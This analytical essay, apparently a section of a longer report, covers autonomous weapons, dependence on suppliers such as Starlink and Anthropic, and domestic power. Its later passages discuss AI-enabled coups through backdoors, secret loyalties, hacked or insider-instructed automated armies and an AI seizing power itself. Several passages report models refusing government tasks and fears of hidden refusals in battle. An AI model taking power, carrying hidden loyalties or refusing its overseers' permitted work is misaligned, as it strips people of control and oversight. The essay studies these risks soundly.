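In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care* (2020), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argued that the great powers would be among the losers. Their advantage, he wrote, rests on decades of technological lead and vast spending on training and equipment, and a weapon that improves as fast as software would cancel much of that investment. He added that even if the ranking of military powers stayed the same, a weapon that strongly favoured attackers might leave the top state unsafe, however large its technical lead.

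He was largely right about small drones. A country that would struggle to build a modern fighter jet now exports attack drones to the US Army. His second point looks weaker, because on land in Ukraine, drones have mostly helped defenders. The satellites, submarines and aircraft that make up most of the great powers' lead also still take years to build, however fast the software improves.

Aguirre's argument also depends on who can write the better software. If good targeting models run on cheap chips and any competent team can train one, fast updates will favour whoever is closest to the fighting. But if improvement comes to depend on AI that designs and tests the next version, fast updates will favour the state with the most compute, widening the gap that Aguirre expected them to close.

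Aguirre supported his warning with an estimate of what killing by drone might cost. He imagined palm-sized machines made of a microdrone, a bullet and smartphone components, at $100 each in mass production. He doubled the price to cover delivery and assumed that half the drones would succeed:

$100 × 2 ÷ 0.5 = $400 per death.

At that rate, 100,000 deaths would cost $40 million. Aguirre compared this with nuclear weapons, which cost billions to develop and then tens to hundreds of millions per warhead. He thought the whole swarm could fit in a 40-foot shipping container.

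Drones currently cost more than Aguirre assumes. At the $5,000 the Pentagon pays per drone, and with Aguirre's other assumptions unchanged, each death would cost $20,000, and 100,000 deaths would cost $2 billion. American drones are expensive, though, partly because they are larger and the newer ones have to avoid Chinese parts. Brovdi's figure for Ukraine's drone forces, $1,050 for each Russian soldier killed or wounded, is much closer to Aguirre's $400. It would be higher if it counted only deaths. It also isn't evidence about a swarm released in a distant city, because human pilots fly most of Ukraine's drone missions from positions near the front.

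Defences affect the cost per death more than the drone's price does. Ukraine's interceptors hit 90 to 95% of slow long-range drones and about 60% of jet-powered ones, according to a defence investor quoted by Dagens PS. If a city could stop nine in ten of the drones that would otherwise have succeeded, the success rate in Aguirre's estimate would fall from 50% to 5% and the cost per death would rise to $4,000. However, interceptors built to stop a three-metre Shahed may not stop a hand-sized drone, and no city has enough of them to counter 100,000 drones at once.

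A commenter on Aguirre's post objected in 2020 that drones at that price flew only about 100 metres, and that only a state could produce hundreds of thousands of killing machines. Range is now less of an obstacle, as small attack drones threaten everything within about 20 kilometres of the front in Ukraine. Factories there make hundreds of thousands every few weeks, so production is no longer an obstacle for states, though it still is for terrorists. The commenter's simplest objection may be the best one, that most people in a city are indoors or in vehicles at any given moment and, once the first charges went off, would stay there until the drones' batteries ran out.

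Armed groups have adopted drones quickly on a smaller scale. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) reports that drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 two years later, and that the cartels carried out another 260 between January and June 2023. Some of their members have reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly attack drones, although the rise in attacks began before those reports. Kempkey and colleagues stress that people have so far brought human skill rather than AI out of war zones. A cartel is the kind of young, flexible organisation that Horowitz's theory expects to adopt cheap weapons early. Cartels can use drones to terrorise a town, but they cannot replace them by the million.

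### Where the claim of a few owners holds

For drones with onboard targeting, premise 2 is false. Dozens of states can make or buy them, and the number is rising. Few states can currently mass-produce them. Ukraine and Russia are far ahead in output, and China could probably produce the most. Most other industrial countries are behind because they have been slow, and a frightened government could do what Ukraine did in two or three years. China's control of motors and magnets is a more durable form of concentration, and it gives China leverage over many of the states that have these drones, including some of its rivals.

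The claim is much stronger for long-range networks and frontier AI. The United States leads in both, and China is its only close competitor in AI. According to 2025 figures, the two countries have about 90% of the compute. Open-weight models let other states use AI that is a few months behind the frontier, but those states can run far less of it.

So whether premise 2 is true depends on what it takes to win the war in question. A country defending its border against a neighbour's army mainly needs cheap drones and workshops to replace them, and it can have both. A country that has to find and sink ships a thousand kilometres away, or keep up with weapons that AI redesigns every week, depends on things that two states mostly control. Those two states are rivals, though, so other countries have a choice of suppliers that they wouldn't have if one state were in control.

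## Does a state that owns autonomous weapons control them?

Even a country that can choose between rival suppliers depends on its chosen supplier after the weapons arrive. A rifle works for decades without its maker's help, but a drone that relies on satellites, foreign software and another country's intelligence may become useless within days or even minutes if that support is withdrawn, while its owner still has it.

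### What a buyer needs after delivery

The times in this table are rough estimates.

| What the weapon needs | How a supplier can withhold it | When the effect is felt |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite link | Switch off terminals or a whole area | Within minutes |
| AI model or cloud service on the supplier's computers | Close the account | Minutes to days |
| Targeting data | Stop sending it | Hours for moving targets, weeks or more for fixed ones |
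| Software updates | Stop sending them | Weeks to months, as the enemy adapts |
| Spare parts | Refuse to ship them | Months to years |
| Permission to re-export | Refuse it | At once, by the ally waiting for the weapons |

Cutting off spare parts takes the longest to have an effect. The United States stopped supplying parts for Iran's F-14 fighters after the 1979 revolution, yet Iran flew them throughout its eight-year war with Iraq. It kept some in service for decades by stripping others for parts and buying more on the black market.

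Software ages faster. When European governments asked in March 2025 whether the United States could remotely disable their F-35 fighters, the Pentagon answered that the aircraft had no kill switch. But the F-35 needs regular data files describing enemy radars and missiles, and American laboratories prepare these files for most customers. Without new files, the aircraft would still fly, but it would become easier to shoot down as the enemy changed its equipment. A drone in Ukraine would lose its value sooner without updates, because counters to new weapons usually appear there within months.

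A cloud supplier can cut off a military customer almost at once. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some storage and AI services to an Israeli military unit, after The Guardian reported that military intelligence was using them to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. The unit had reportedly moved the data elsewhere by then, so losing the services probably did it little harm.

Re-export rules stop a weapon's owner from giving it away, but not from using it. In 2022 Switzerland refused to let Germany pass on Swiss-made ammunition for the anti-aircraft guns that Germany was sending to Ukraine, so Germany had to pay for a new production line at home.

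Autonomy removes some of this dependence. A drone that runs a targeting model on an onboard chip needs no satellite link on its final approach, and a supplier cannot access it remotely unless the maker built in a way to do so. The owner still needs someone to roughly locate targets and someone to update the software.

### Starlink and American intelligence in Ukraine

Even Ukraine, which should be one of the most independent owners given how many drones it builds, connects its command posts, sea drones, ground robots and some of its heavy bomber drones through Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's SpaceX.

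In 2022 Musk refused a request to switch on Starlink coverage near Sevastopol, in Crimea, where Ukraine wanted to attack the Russian fleet with sea drones. He later wrote that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Reuters reported in 2025 that he had also ordered engineers to cut coverage in parts of southern Ukraine during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in autumn 2022, and that troops lost contact with their reconnaissance drones. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

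A technical fault can cut off a service that an army relies on, just as a deliberate decision can. On 24 July 2025 a software failure took Starlink down worldwide for about two and a half hours. Brovdi, the Ukrainian drone commander, reported that the service had failed along the entire front and that crews had flown missions without sending video back to headquarters.

Russia's army has also possessed equipment that a foreign company could disable. Its troops in Ukraine used smuggled Starlink terminals until early February 2026, when SpaceX, at Ukraine's request, limited service there to terminals that Kyiv had registered. Russian military bloggers complained almost immediately that units had lost their communications, and analysts thought the disruption helped Ukrainian counterattacks that month.

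Ukraine also depends on the American government, whose intelligence helps it choose targets for long-range strikes and gives it warning of missile launches. On 5 March 2025, five days after an angry meeting between Trump and Zelensky at the White House, the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine. It had already halted arms deliveries, and it also suspended Ukraine's access to a government portal for commercial satellite images. The intelligence sharing resumed on 11 March, after Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire.

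The military effect of those six days is hard to isolate. At about that time, Russian troops retook most of the territory Ukraine held in Russia's Kursk region, and some Ukrainian soldiers blamed the pause. But Russian drones had been attacking the supply road into the area for weeks, and Ukraine might have lost the territory anyway. Most of the short-range drones at the front did not need American intelligence, and crews kept flying them.

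The political effect was clearer. Sechser and Fuhrmann found that threats of military force usually fail, but Ukraine made a concession within a week of losing its supplier's help. The pause was probably only part of the reason, since agreeing also put pressure on Russia to do the same.

Ukraine has since found other sources. In January 2026 President Emmanuel Macron said that France was now providing two-thirds of Ukraine's intelligence. He had reason to overstate the figure, but even a much smaller share would make another American pause less dangerous.

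### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also refuse the world's strongest military power. Bowne (2023) explains in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* that AI companies can do so because they fund and lead the development of AI, mainly for civilian customers. Governments, by contrast, funded most earlier military technologies.

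American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on military use and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

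Anthropic gave different reasons for its positions on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, the company argued that AI had made things possible that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing laws.

The Pentagon objected mostly to a vendor deciding how the military could use AI. Its spokesman Sean Parnell said in February 2026 that it had no interest in using AI to develop weapons that operate without human involvement, and that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors would never hold a veto over his department. He gave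 the company three days to lift its restrictions on Claude. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without them.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with it. In early March the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk under two separate laws. Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, which reached opposite results.

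On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, set aside one designation. The law behind it concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. She found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public, and noted that officials had not behaved as if they feared sabotage. On 4 March, a day after the formal decision, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, had sent Amodei a draft contract and written, "I think we are very close here."

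On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). That designation rests on a second law, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the law concerns what Anthropic does, not its motives.

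On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Unless a court or the Pentagon changes the decision, military contractors have to keep Claude out of their Pentagon work, despite Anthropic's victory in California.

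Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes his complaint that the company's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, a longer list than the two restrictions in the California record. He also said the Pentagon no longer used Claude for war. The Pentagon had used it in Iran even after the talks collapsed. It had also given its own offices 180 days to remove the software, which suggests that a buyer that chooses to leave an AI supplier needs months to do so.

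### Is a developer's influence over its model a security risk?

In a four-page memo in March, Michael set out the government's argument that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, perhaps through a hidden backdoor. The evidence in California refuted this. Anthropic delivers a fixed model, and afterwards cannot alter it, shut it down or see what the military types into it. The government gave up the claim that Anthropic could manipulate a delivered model, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

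The appeals court accepted a second version of the argument, about what happens before delivery. Nobody can read a large AI model line by line to learn what it will do, because its behaviour comes from training. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, such as helping to make biological weapons. It could train the next version to refuse whatever its contract forbids, and the buyer might not find out until battle. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. According to Lawfare, the government likewise said in the California case that it feared undisclosed guardrails that enforce the company's own morality.

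The majority pointed out that Claude had refused tasks from government users more than once, and that a dispute had arisen over whether the contract allowed its use in an operation abroad.

Anthropic had answers to most of this. Its restrictions on the military were contractual, and it had no technical means of enforcing them. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it. One set of refusals that the government cited repeatedly came from the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which a public health agency was using, and Anthropic worked to fix them. In a conversation with a contractor, an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in the operation abroad, and Amodei then told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. The company's lawyer added that a government that dislikes a model can choose not to buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals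 Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

The government is right about the technology, because testers can try a model in thousands of situations and still miss one that nobody thought of. But this is true of every developer's model, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" AI. Anthropic differed from its competitors mainly in saying openly what it would not support. A developer that had the same objections but kept quiet about them would be more dangerous to a general, and punishing Anthropic gives other developers a reason to keep quiet.

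Thayer (2026) puts the government's case more practically in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He objects to a supplier of mission-critical AI reserving control over lawful military uses, because this leaves commanders uncertain. Thayer had filed a brief supporting the government, but his point is fair, since an army that has planned around a model cannot replace it quickly. That is a good reason to refuse the contract or keep a second supplier ready, but a much weaker reason to label the company a national security risk. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that contractors would now have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

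The ruling could reach far beyond AI. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* points out that a software company might now count as a supply chain risk if it can cut off a customer who doesn't pay, or if it can send out updates. By that standard, the United States is a supply chain risk for most foreign buyers of American weapons.

### A few suppliers, and the governments above them

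If ten armies rely on one company's software, the company can weaken all ten with a single decision. More militaries are coming to rely on Maven, the Palantir system that the Pentagon uses. NATO's operational command has it too, and Poland signed a five-year, roughly $300 million deal for it on 27 November 2026. The Polish defence minister promised that the servers and data would stay with the Polish armed forces and that Poland would hold "all the keys".

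Banner and Backbone's newsletter *This Week in Palantalk* doubts that using Polish servers gives Poland control. The servers determine where the data is stored, but Palantir still writes and updates the software, and it is unclear what Poland would do if it wanted to leave Palantir in the third year. Poland could presumably keep using the installed version for a while, as the Pentagon could with Claude.

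Suppliers have a commercial reason not to abuse this position, because cutting off one customer frightens the rest. This incentive is strongest where customers can switch to another supplier. France announced in June that its domestic intelligence service would replace Palantir with a French supplier. Poland's minister said that no European company could match Maven, so he bought it despite the risk.

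Governments also have power over the suppliers, though the Anthropic dispute suggests that they can ban a product more easily than they can force a company to supply it. Hegseth banned Claude from military work, but he never carried out his threat to make Anthropic provide it on his terms. His financial leverage was limited, because an agreement worth up to $200 million is about 0.01% of the nearly $2 trillion at which investors valued Anthropic in November, although the company says that the blacklisting has cost it billions in lost business. A firm that depended mainly on defence contracts would have found it much harder to refuse.

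The Pentagon still faces such conditions after excluding Anthropic. OpenAI says its own Pentagon contracts also rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). How firmly those terms bind is disputed, and Amodei reportedly dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. But if two of the leading American developers hold to similar limits, the Pentagon has fewer alternatives than Hegseth implied.

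A foreign buyer is in a weaker position, because either the company or the company's government can refuse it. If an American developer didn't want to build weapons software for Poland, Washington would struggle to force it to. If the developer agreed, Washington could still stop it with an export ban. Many states may therefore own autonomous weapons while only a few can use them in a war that the suppliers' governments oppose. This makes part of premise 2 plausible again, though it looked false when the only test was whether states could buy or build the drones.

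### Can a state free itself from its suppliers?

*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) defines AI sovereignty as the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI. It suggests two measures, the share of a country's AI computing power that comes from its own sources and the share of its frontier models that does. The two can differ widely, since a country might own every server but none of the models running on them. The paper compares AI with air power, where a country that buys fighters but cannot design and build them will always rely on a foreign partner.

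Domestic production is the most complete remedy. Ukraine has shown that it is realistic for small drones, although many of the motors and magnets would still come from China. Most countries lack the means to build frontier AI. Domestic production also does not guarantee that the armed forces will have control, since Anthropic, an American company, refused the Pentagon. Domestic data centres can also be attacked, and Clancy and Naugle note that Iran has targeted some data centres with drones.

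Open-weight models protect a state from being cut off, and its defence ministry can retrain them to remove refusals. But the Pentagon's argument against Anthropic applies here too. A state can have a model's parameters without knowing what the developer trained into it, and the best open models are Chinese. Taiwan's army would have more reason to suspect a Chinese model than the Pentagon had to suspect Claude.

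Another possibility is escrow, in which a supplier deposits its source code with a third party, who releases it to the buyer if the supplier withdraws. This could work well for a drone's flight software if the buyer employs engineers who can maintain it, but it is difficult to get suppliers to agree. Britain threatened in 2006 not to buy the F-35 unless it got access to sensitive technology, but the United States kept the source code. For a large AI model, the deposit would have to include the trained parameters, and the buyer would need the chips to run them. The buyer would then have a working copy that the developer could not switch off, which is roughly what the Pentagon had with Claude. Escrow would not resolve the Pentagon's worry about the next version, because an escrow agreement cannot make a company train one.

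States that buy jointly can demand better terms than any of them would get alone, such as a right to inspect the code or long notice before they are cut off. They can also share the cost of a substitute, as European countries did with Galileo, their alternative to American GPS, though that took more than a decade. But partners also acquire vetoes over one another. Germany, which builds the Eurofighter jet with Britain, Italy and Spain, for years blocked new sales of the aircraft to Saudi Arabia that Britain wanted to make.

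For many states, the cheapest protection is probably a second supplier. Suppose, for illustration, that a weapon needs five foreign inputs and each has a 5% chance of becoming unavailable in a crisis. The chance of losing at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If each input has two independent suppliers, the chance of losing both is 0.25%, and the chance of losing at least one input falls to about 1.2%. Real suppliers are often not independent, however. Two American companies are subject to the same export laws, so a state that fears being cut off by Washington gains little from buying from both.

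## What happens inside a country when its army no longer needs soldiers?

A government that makes all its own weapons and software still depends on the people who use them. A leader who wants to close parliament or clear a square has to give the order to people who can refuse. Autonomous weapons could end this dependence. If one president or general could command a whole army without anyone's cooperation, it would be misleading to say that a state that owns these weapons was deciding humanity's future as a whole, because most of its citizens would have no more say than foreigners.

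### When soldiers refuse

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Some soldiers broke windows to get in, but many moved slowly, and they never dragged the lawmakers out of the chamber. About two and a half hours after the declaration, 190 lawmakers voted to cancel it. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office four months later, it credited the cancellation partly to how passively soldiers and police had carried out their orders. In Moscow in August 1991, elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days.

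The political scientist Erica Chenoweth, in an interview with the Belfer Center, explained such failures with an idea from Gene Sharp, a theorist of nonviolent action, that every ruler relies entirely on the obedience of people in "pillars of support", including the army. A 2013 forum post, *Near-Term Risk*, applied the idea to drones, arguing that someone like Hitler can persuade soldiers to do terrible things but has to persuade them first, whereas a tyrant with an army of combat drones could attack without risking a mutiny.

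If a plot needs n people, and each independently refuses with probability p, the chance that nobody refuses is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls exponentially as n grows.

| Chance that each person refuses | 5 people needed | 50 people needed | 500 people needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 95% | 61% |
| 1% | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 59% | 0.5% | almost 0 |

At a 1% refusal rate, a plotter who needs 500 people will almost certainly meet a refusal, and one who needs five probably won't.

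The calculation assumes that people decide independently, but soldiers live together, hear the same rumours and watch one another. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a unit is completely loyal and a 10% chance that its mood has turned, in which case each soldier has a 10% chance of refusing. The average refusal rate is still 1%, but the number of people now makes very little difference, because the chance that nobody refuses is about 90% with 500 people and 96% with five.

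One refusal may not stop an order from being carried out either. In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion of about 500 men ordered them to shoot Jews in the Polish village of Józefów, and offered to excuse those who did not feel up to it. According to Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992), about a dozen accepted at once. More dropped out during the day, but the rest killed some 1,500 people. In Beijing in 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. The authorities imprisoned him and found other commanders.

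Soldiers who refuse orders protect people when many refuse at once and the ruler cannot replace them in time. Soldiers' influence on one another can help, because each one who hesitates makes it easier for the next to hesitate.

Machines running copies of one model would have no such waverers. If 100,000 drones respond to an order in the same way, they count as one soldier in the calculation. Partial automation leaves more people who can refuse. A force of 500,000 machines with one supervisor for every fifty would still need 10,000 people, though a ruler could select 10,000 loyalists more easily than 500,000. Remotely piloted drones keep at least one person per aircraft who can refuse, even if that person never has to face the crowd.

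### How often refusal brings down a government

The best-known evidence comes from Stephan and Chenoweth's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), which compared major resistance campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. One reason they give is that soldiers and officials are more likely to change sides when the opposition is not trying to kill them. Shooting unarmed people also tends to turn the government's own supporters against it, while a government can easily justify shooting at armed rebels.

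In Harvard Gazette's *Why nonviolent resistance beats violent force in effecting social, political change* (2019), Chenoweth lists shifts in the security forces' loyalty second among the things a nonviolent campaign needs, after large and sustained participation. *Civil Resistance and Military Dynamics* (Nepstad, 2016) cites a finding from Chenoweth and Stephan's 2011 book that civil resistance is 46 times more likely to achieve regime change if the military defects.

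That figure is almost certainly a ratio of odds, since a probability can rise 46-fold only if it starts at about 2% or less. A 46-fold increase in odds would raise a campaign's chance of success from 25% to about 94%. Even this probably overstates the effect of defection. Soldiers prefer to be on the winning side, so many defect because the government is already falling. Peace Science Digest's *Does Security Force Fragmentation Make Defections More or Less Likely?* summarises research by Dworschak (2020) in which soldiers' beliefs about who will win affect whether they join an uprising.

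More recent work also complicates the link between nonviolence and defection. *Disaggregating Defection* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates, 2025) describes the evidence so far as "limited and mixed", partly because earlier studies lumped different kinds of disloyalty together. It finds that nonviolent campaigns make soldiers more likely to shirk, to criticise the government or to withdraw their support from it, while desertion and switching sides are more likely during violent campaigns. The soldiers in Seoul mostly shirked. A machine could presumably malfunction with the same effect, but it would not shirk because it had doubts about the president.

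Even a successful defection can leave the army in charge, as Chenoweth said of Egypt in Dawson College's *Changing sides doesn't always make for transformation* (2017). The generals abandoned President Hosni Mubarak in 2011 but overthrew his elected successor in 2013. Enough members of the security forces, all of them human, then obeyed orders to clear a protest camp in Cairo, and they killed more than 800 people in a single day.

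Soldiers' refusal is therefore an unreliable check, and a country with good courts and honest elections should rarely need it. But it matters most when a leader has decided to ignore them, and at that point it has no obvious replacement.

### Mass armies and the right to vote

The need for soldiers may have affected politics long before any soldier refused an order. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2014) examines the size of armies in thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. It attributes the growth of armies in the nineteenth century mainly to railways, which made it possible to move and feed huge numbers of men. Armies shrank in the late twentieth century because weapons that could strike accurately from a distance made mass armies less useful. The French Revolution, which historians often credit with inventing the mass army, made little difference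 to army size in the paper's data.

Some writers connect mass armies with political rights. *War and Endogenous Democracy* (Ticchi and Vindigni, 2008) argues that ruling elites gave ordinary men the vote partly because men with a stake in the state fight harder for it. *The Conscription of Wealth* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2010) found that countries that mobilised mass armies for the First World War raised taxes on the rich much more than countries that did not. Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men and many women in 1918, and set a lower age limit for men who had served in the war. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting 18-year-olds to fight in Vietnam.

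If mass armies helped to create democracy, armies of machines might help to undo it, but there are good reasons to doubt this. The Soviet Union had no free elections despite having one of the largest armies in history, and North Korea has none today despite having more than a million soldiers. Britain greatly widened the vote in 1867 and 1884 without conscription. Britain and the United States ended conscription decades ago, and their citizens kept the vote.

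One reason they kept it may be that governments still needed them as workers and taxpayers. The introduction to *How AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, 80,000 Hours' interview with Forethought researcher Tom Davidson, argues that the Industrial Revolution let democracy flourish because countries needed educated and empowered citizens to use new technology. Advanced AI could reverse this by doing the work of both soldiers and civilians.

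Oil states are a rough guide to what happens when a government does not need its people's taxes. Many are autocracies, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one. An established democracy may therefore survive even if its rulers no longer depend on their citizens, but a country that was never democratic would have much less reason to become so.

### Routes to a seizure of power

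In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar gave the most detailed account of how this could go wrong, and identified three dangers. Leaders could make AI systems loyal to them personally rather than to the law or the institution. Somebody could build a secret loyalty into AI systems. Or a few people could get exclusive access to AI that is much better than everyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design.

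In his interview with Wiblin (2025), Davidson describes three ways a small group might use such AI. The group could turn the country's existing armed forces against its government in a military coup. A private group could build its own armed force. An elected leader could use AI to dismantle the checks on his power one at a time.

Autonomous weapons matter most in a military coup. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists several ways to take over an automated army, including political pressure, hacking, backdoors and instructions that insiders add to the software. The plotters could be foreign enemies, employees of the companies that build the army, or politicians already in office. They might not need to control the whole army. Human coups have often succeeded with a few battalions, because the rest of the army would rather wait than fight its own side.

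A private army looks harder to build. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a company at the technological frontier could build one very quickly if robots were already building robots and factories. Otherwise, the company would have to hide a weapons industry from its own government. Ukraine needed hundreds of firms and years of war to produce drones by the million, so for now an attentive government should notice such a buildup.

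An elected leader who gradually removes checks on their own power needs autonomous weapons least. Politicians in several countries have already weakened courts, electoral bodies and the press with ordinary laws and loyal appointees. AI could speed this up by replacing civil servants who object. Autonomous weapons would become important later, if the leader lost an election and refused to leave, because the police and the army would normally then have to choose whether to support the leader.

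According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, Amodei also fears that there would be too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He considers mass surveillance and mass propaganda by a democracy against its own people completely illegitimate, and suggests new laws or even a constitutional amendment to protect civil liberties. But he does not rule out autonomous weapons, because he thinks democracies may need them for defence. A democracy that followed his advice would therefore have a drone army and depend on rules to keep it from being used at home.

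A coup of this kind could also backfire on the people who launch it. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power for them, and could not easily use other humans to control it as it did so. If the AI had goals of its own, the coup would make it much easier for the AI to take power itself. This gives an ambitious leader a selfish reason for caution, but only if he believes the AI might act against him.

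### Bogosian and his critics

In his 2017 reply to Bogosian, Lee Sharkey argued that a regime with autonomous weapons might no longer need a social contract with its people. It could crush any dissent, and it would need less public approval to go to war.

Bogosian replied that the outcome of a rebellion rarely depends on firepower. Rebels already have far weaker weapons than governments, and private citizens do not own tanks or fighter jets. To pacify a rebellion, a government has to gather intelligence, work with local people and persuade them that it is legitimate. He thought autonomous weapons would be terrible at all three. Governments mostly control crowds through psychology and non-lethal equipment, which riot police already have.

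*Rage Against the Machines* (Lyall and Wilson, 2009) studied insurgencies since 1800 and found that more mechanised armies were less likely to defeat them. It suggests this is because soldiers in vehicles have less contact with local people and so learn less about who the insurgents are. However, surveillance AI, which governments have more of now than in 2017, could supply much of the information that those soldiers missed.

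Bogosian also thought that stability can be good. In his opinion, most violent uprisings in history were unjustified, and fewer of them would do more good than harm. He added that peaceful resistance works better than violence. Another commenter, who had read Chenoweth's work, pointed out that peaceful resistance succeeds partly because members of the regime defect and people stop doing the jobs the regime depends on. If robots did those jobs, peaceful resistance might lose its advantage over violence.

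This is the strongest objection to his argument, and he partly conceded it. He wrote that an army of generally intelligent robots would let leaders suppress a rebellion without worrying about the loyalty of police and soldiers. In 2017 he thought this too speculative to plan for, and suggested that by the time such robots existed, people should make sure they had ethical guidelines against killing their own people or supporting evil governments. The scenario is harder to call speculative in 2026, when AI agents can already do many kinds of skilled work without supervision, although no army is close to running without people.

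The psychologist Geoffrey Miller was less worried about protests than about who could issue the orders. In his scenario, a president loses an election but still has the launch codes for an invincible robot army. Human soldiers and secret service agents have learned to respect election results, and would escort the president out of the White House. The robots would instead escort the agents out, until the agents accepted the president as dictator. When Bogosian compared robots with existing jets and armoured vehicles, a commenter answered that jets still need several people to operate them, all of whom need a reason to cooperate.

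Bogosian's better point is that human soldiers commit war crimes, kill their own side and break the rules, with "no shortage of cases", as he told one critic. A machine does not rape prisoners or take revenge for a dead friend. Replacing an undisciplined militia with machines that follow the laws of war would probably save many civilians. But while machines could reduce the atrocities that soldiers commit against orders, they could also make it easier for governments to carry out atrocities of their own, and governments organised most of the largest mass killings of the twentieth century. The police battalion at Józefów suggests that those governments seldom lacked willing killers, so machines might not have made those killings much worse. Machines would make more difference to a government whose soldiers would have refused.

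Bogosian later moved closer to his critics. He came to think that control of the weapons in a domestic power struggle was a more important and more neglected issue than accidents or moral dilemmas. He also accepted that liberal states would be less likely to use the weapons for policing, so bad regimes would gain most of the added stability. This weakens his case that stability is good, because people under those regimes would have the best reasons to rebel.

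### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

If soldiers' refusal is valuable, engineers could try to build it into the machines. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents working for a government should refuse to break the law even when their superiors tell them to, much as soldiers must disobey clearly illegal orders. This could be better than human refusal in one respect. A well-designed model would refuse in every unit at once, and nobody could coerce it by threatening its family, as they could a soldier.

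Bogosian expected that machines able to lead large formations would have something like general intelligence, so people could require them to have decent moral judgment too. A commenter doubted this and suggested that many narrow machines could do the job together, each with little understanding. For drones, the commenter has been right so far. The small targeting models in Ukraine can recognise vehicles but can't judge whether an order is constitutional. Only the larger AI systems that plan operations and pass on orders could refuse, and a plotter able to send coordinates straight to the drones would bypass them.

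Seoul also shows how hard the legal judgment can be. The South Korean constitution allows a president to declare martial law, and the court took four months to rule that Yoon had acted illegally, while a machine would have had minutes to decide. A soldier who doubts an order can stall without settling whether it is legal. Designers could copy this by preventing military AI from acting against people inside the country until a court or parliament confirms the order. That rule would be risky during an invasion, when parliament might be unable to meet.

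A government also has to want machines that can refuse its orders, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that armed forces will resist the idea. A general could reasonably ask how to tell a model that refuses to join a coup from one that refuses to fight a lawful war. Only extensive testing could answer that question.

### Giving several people the keys

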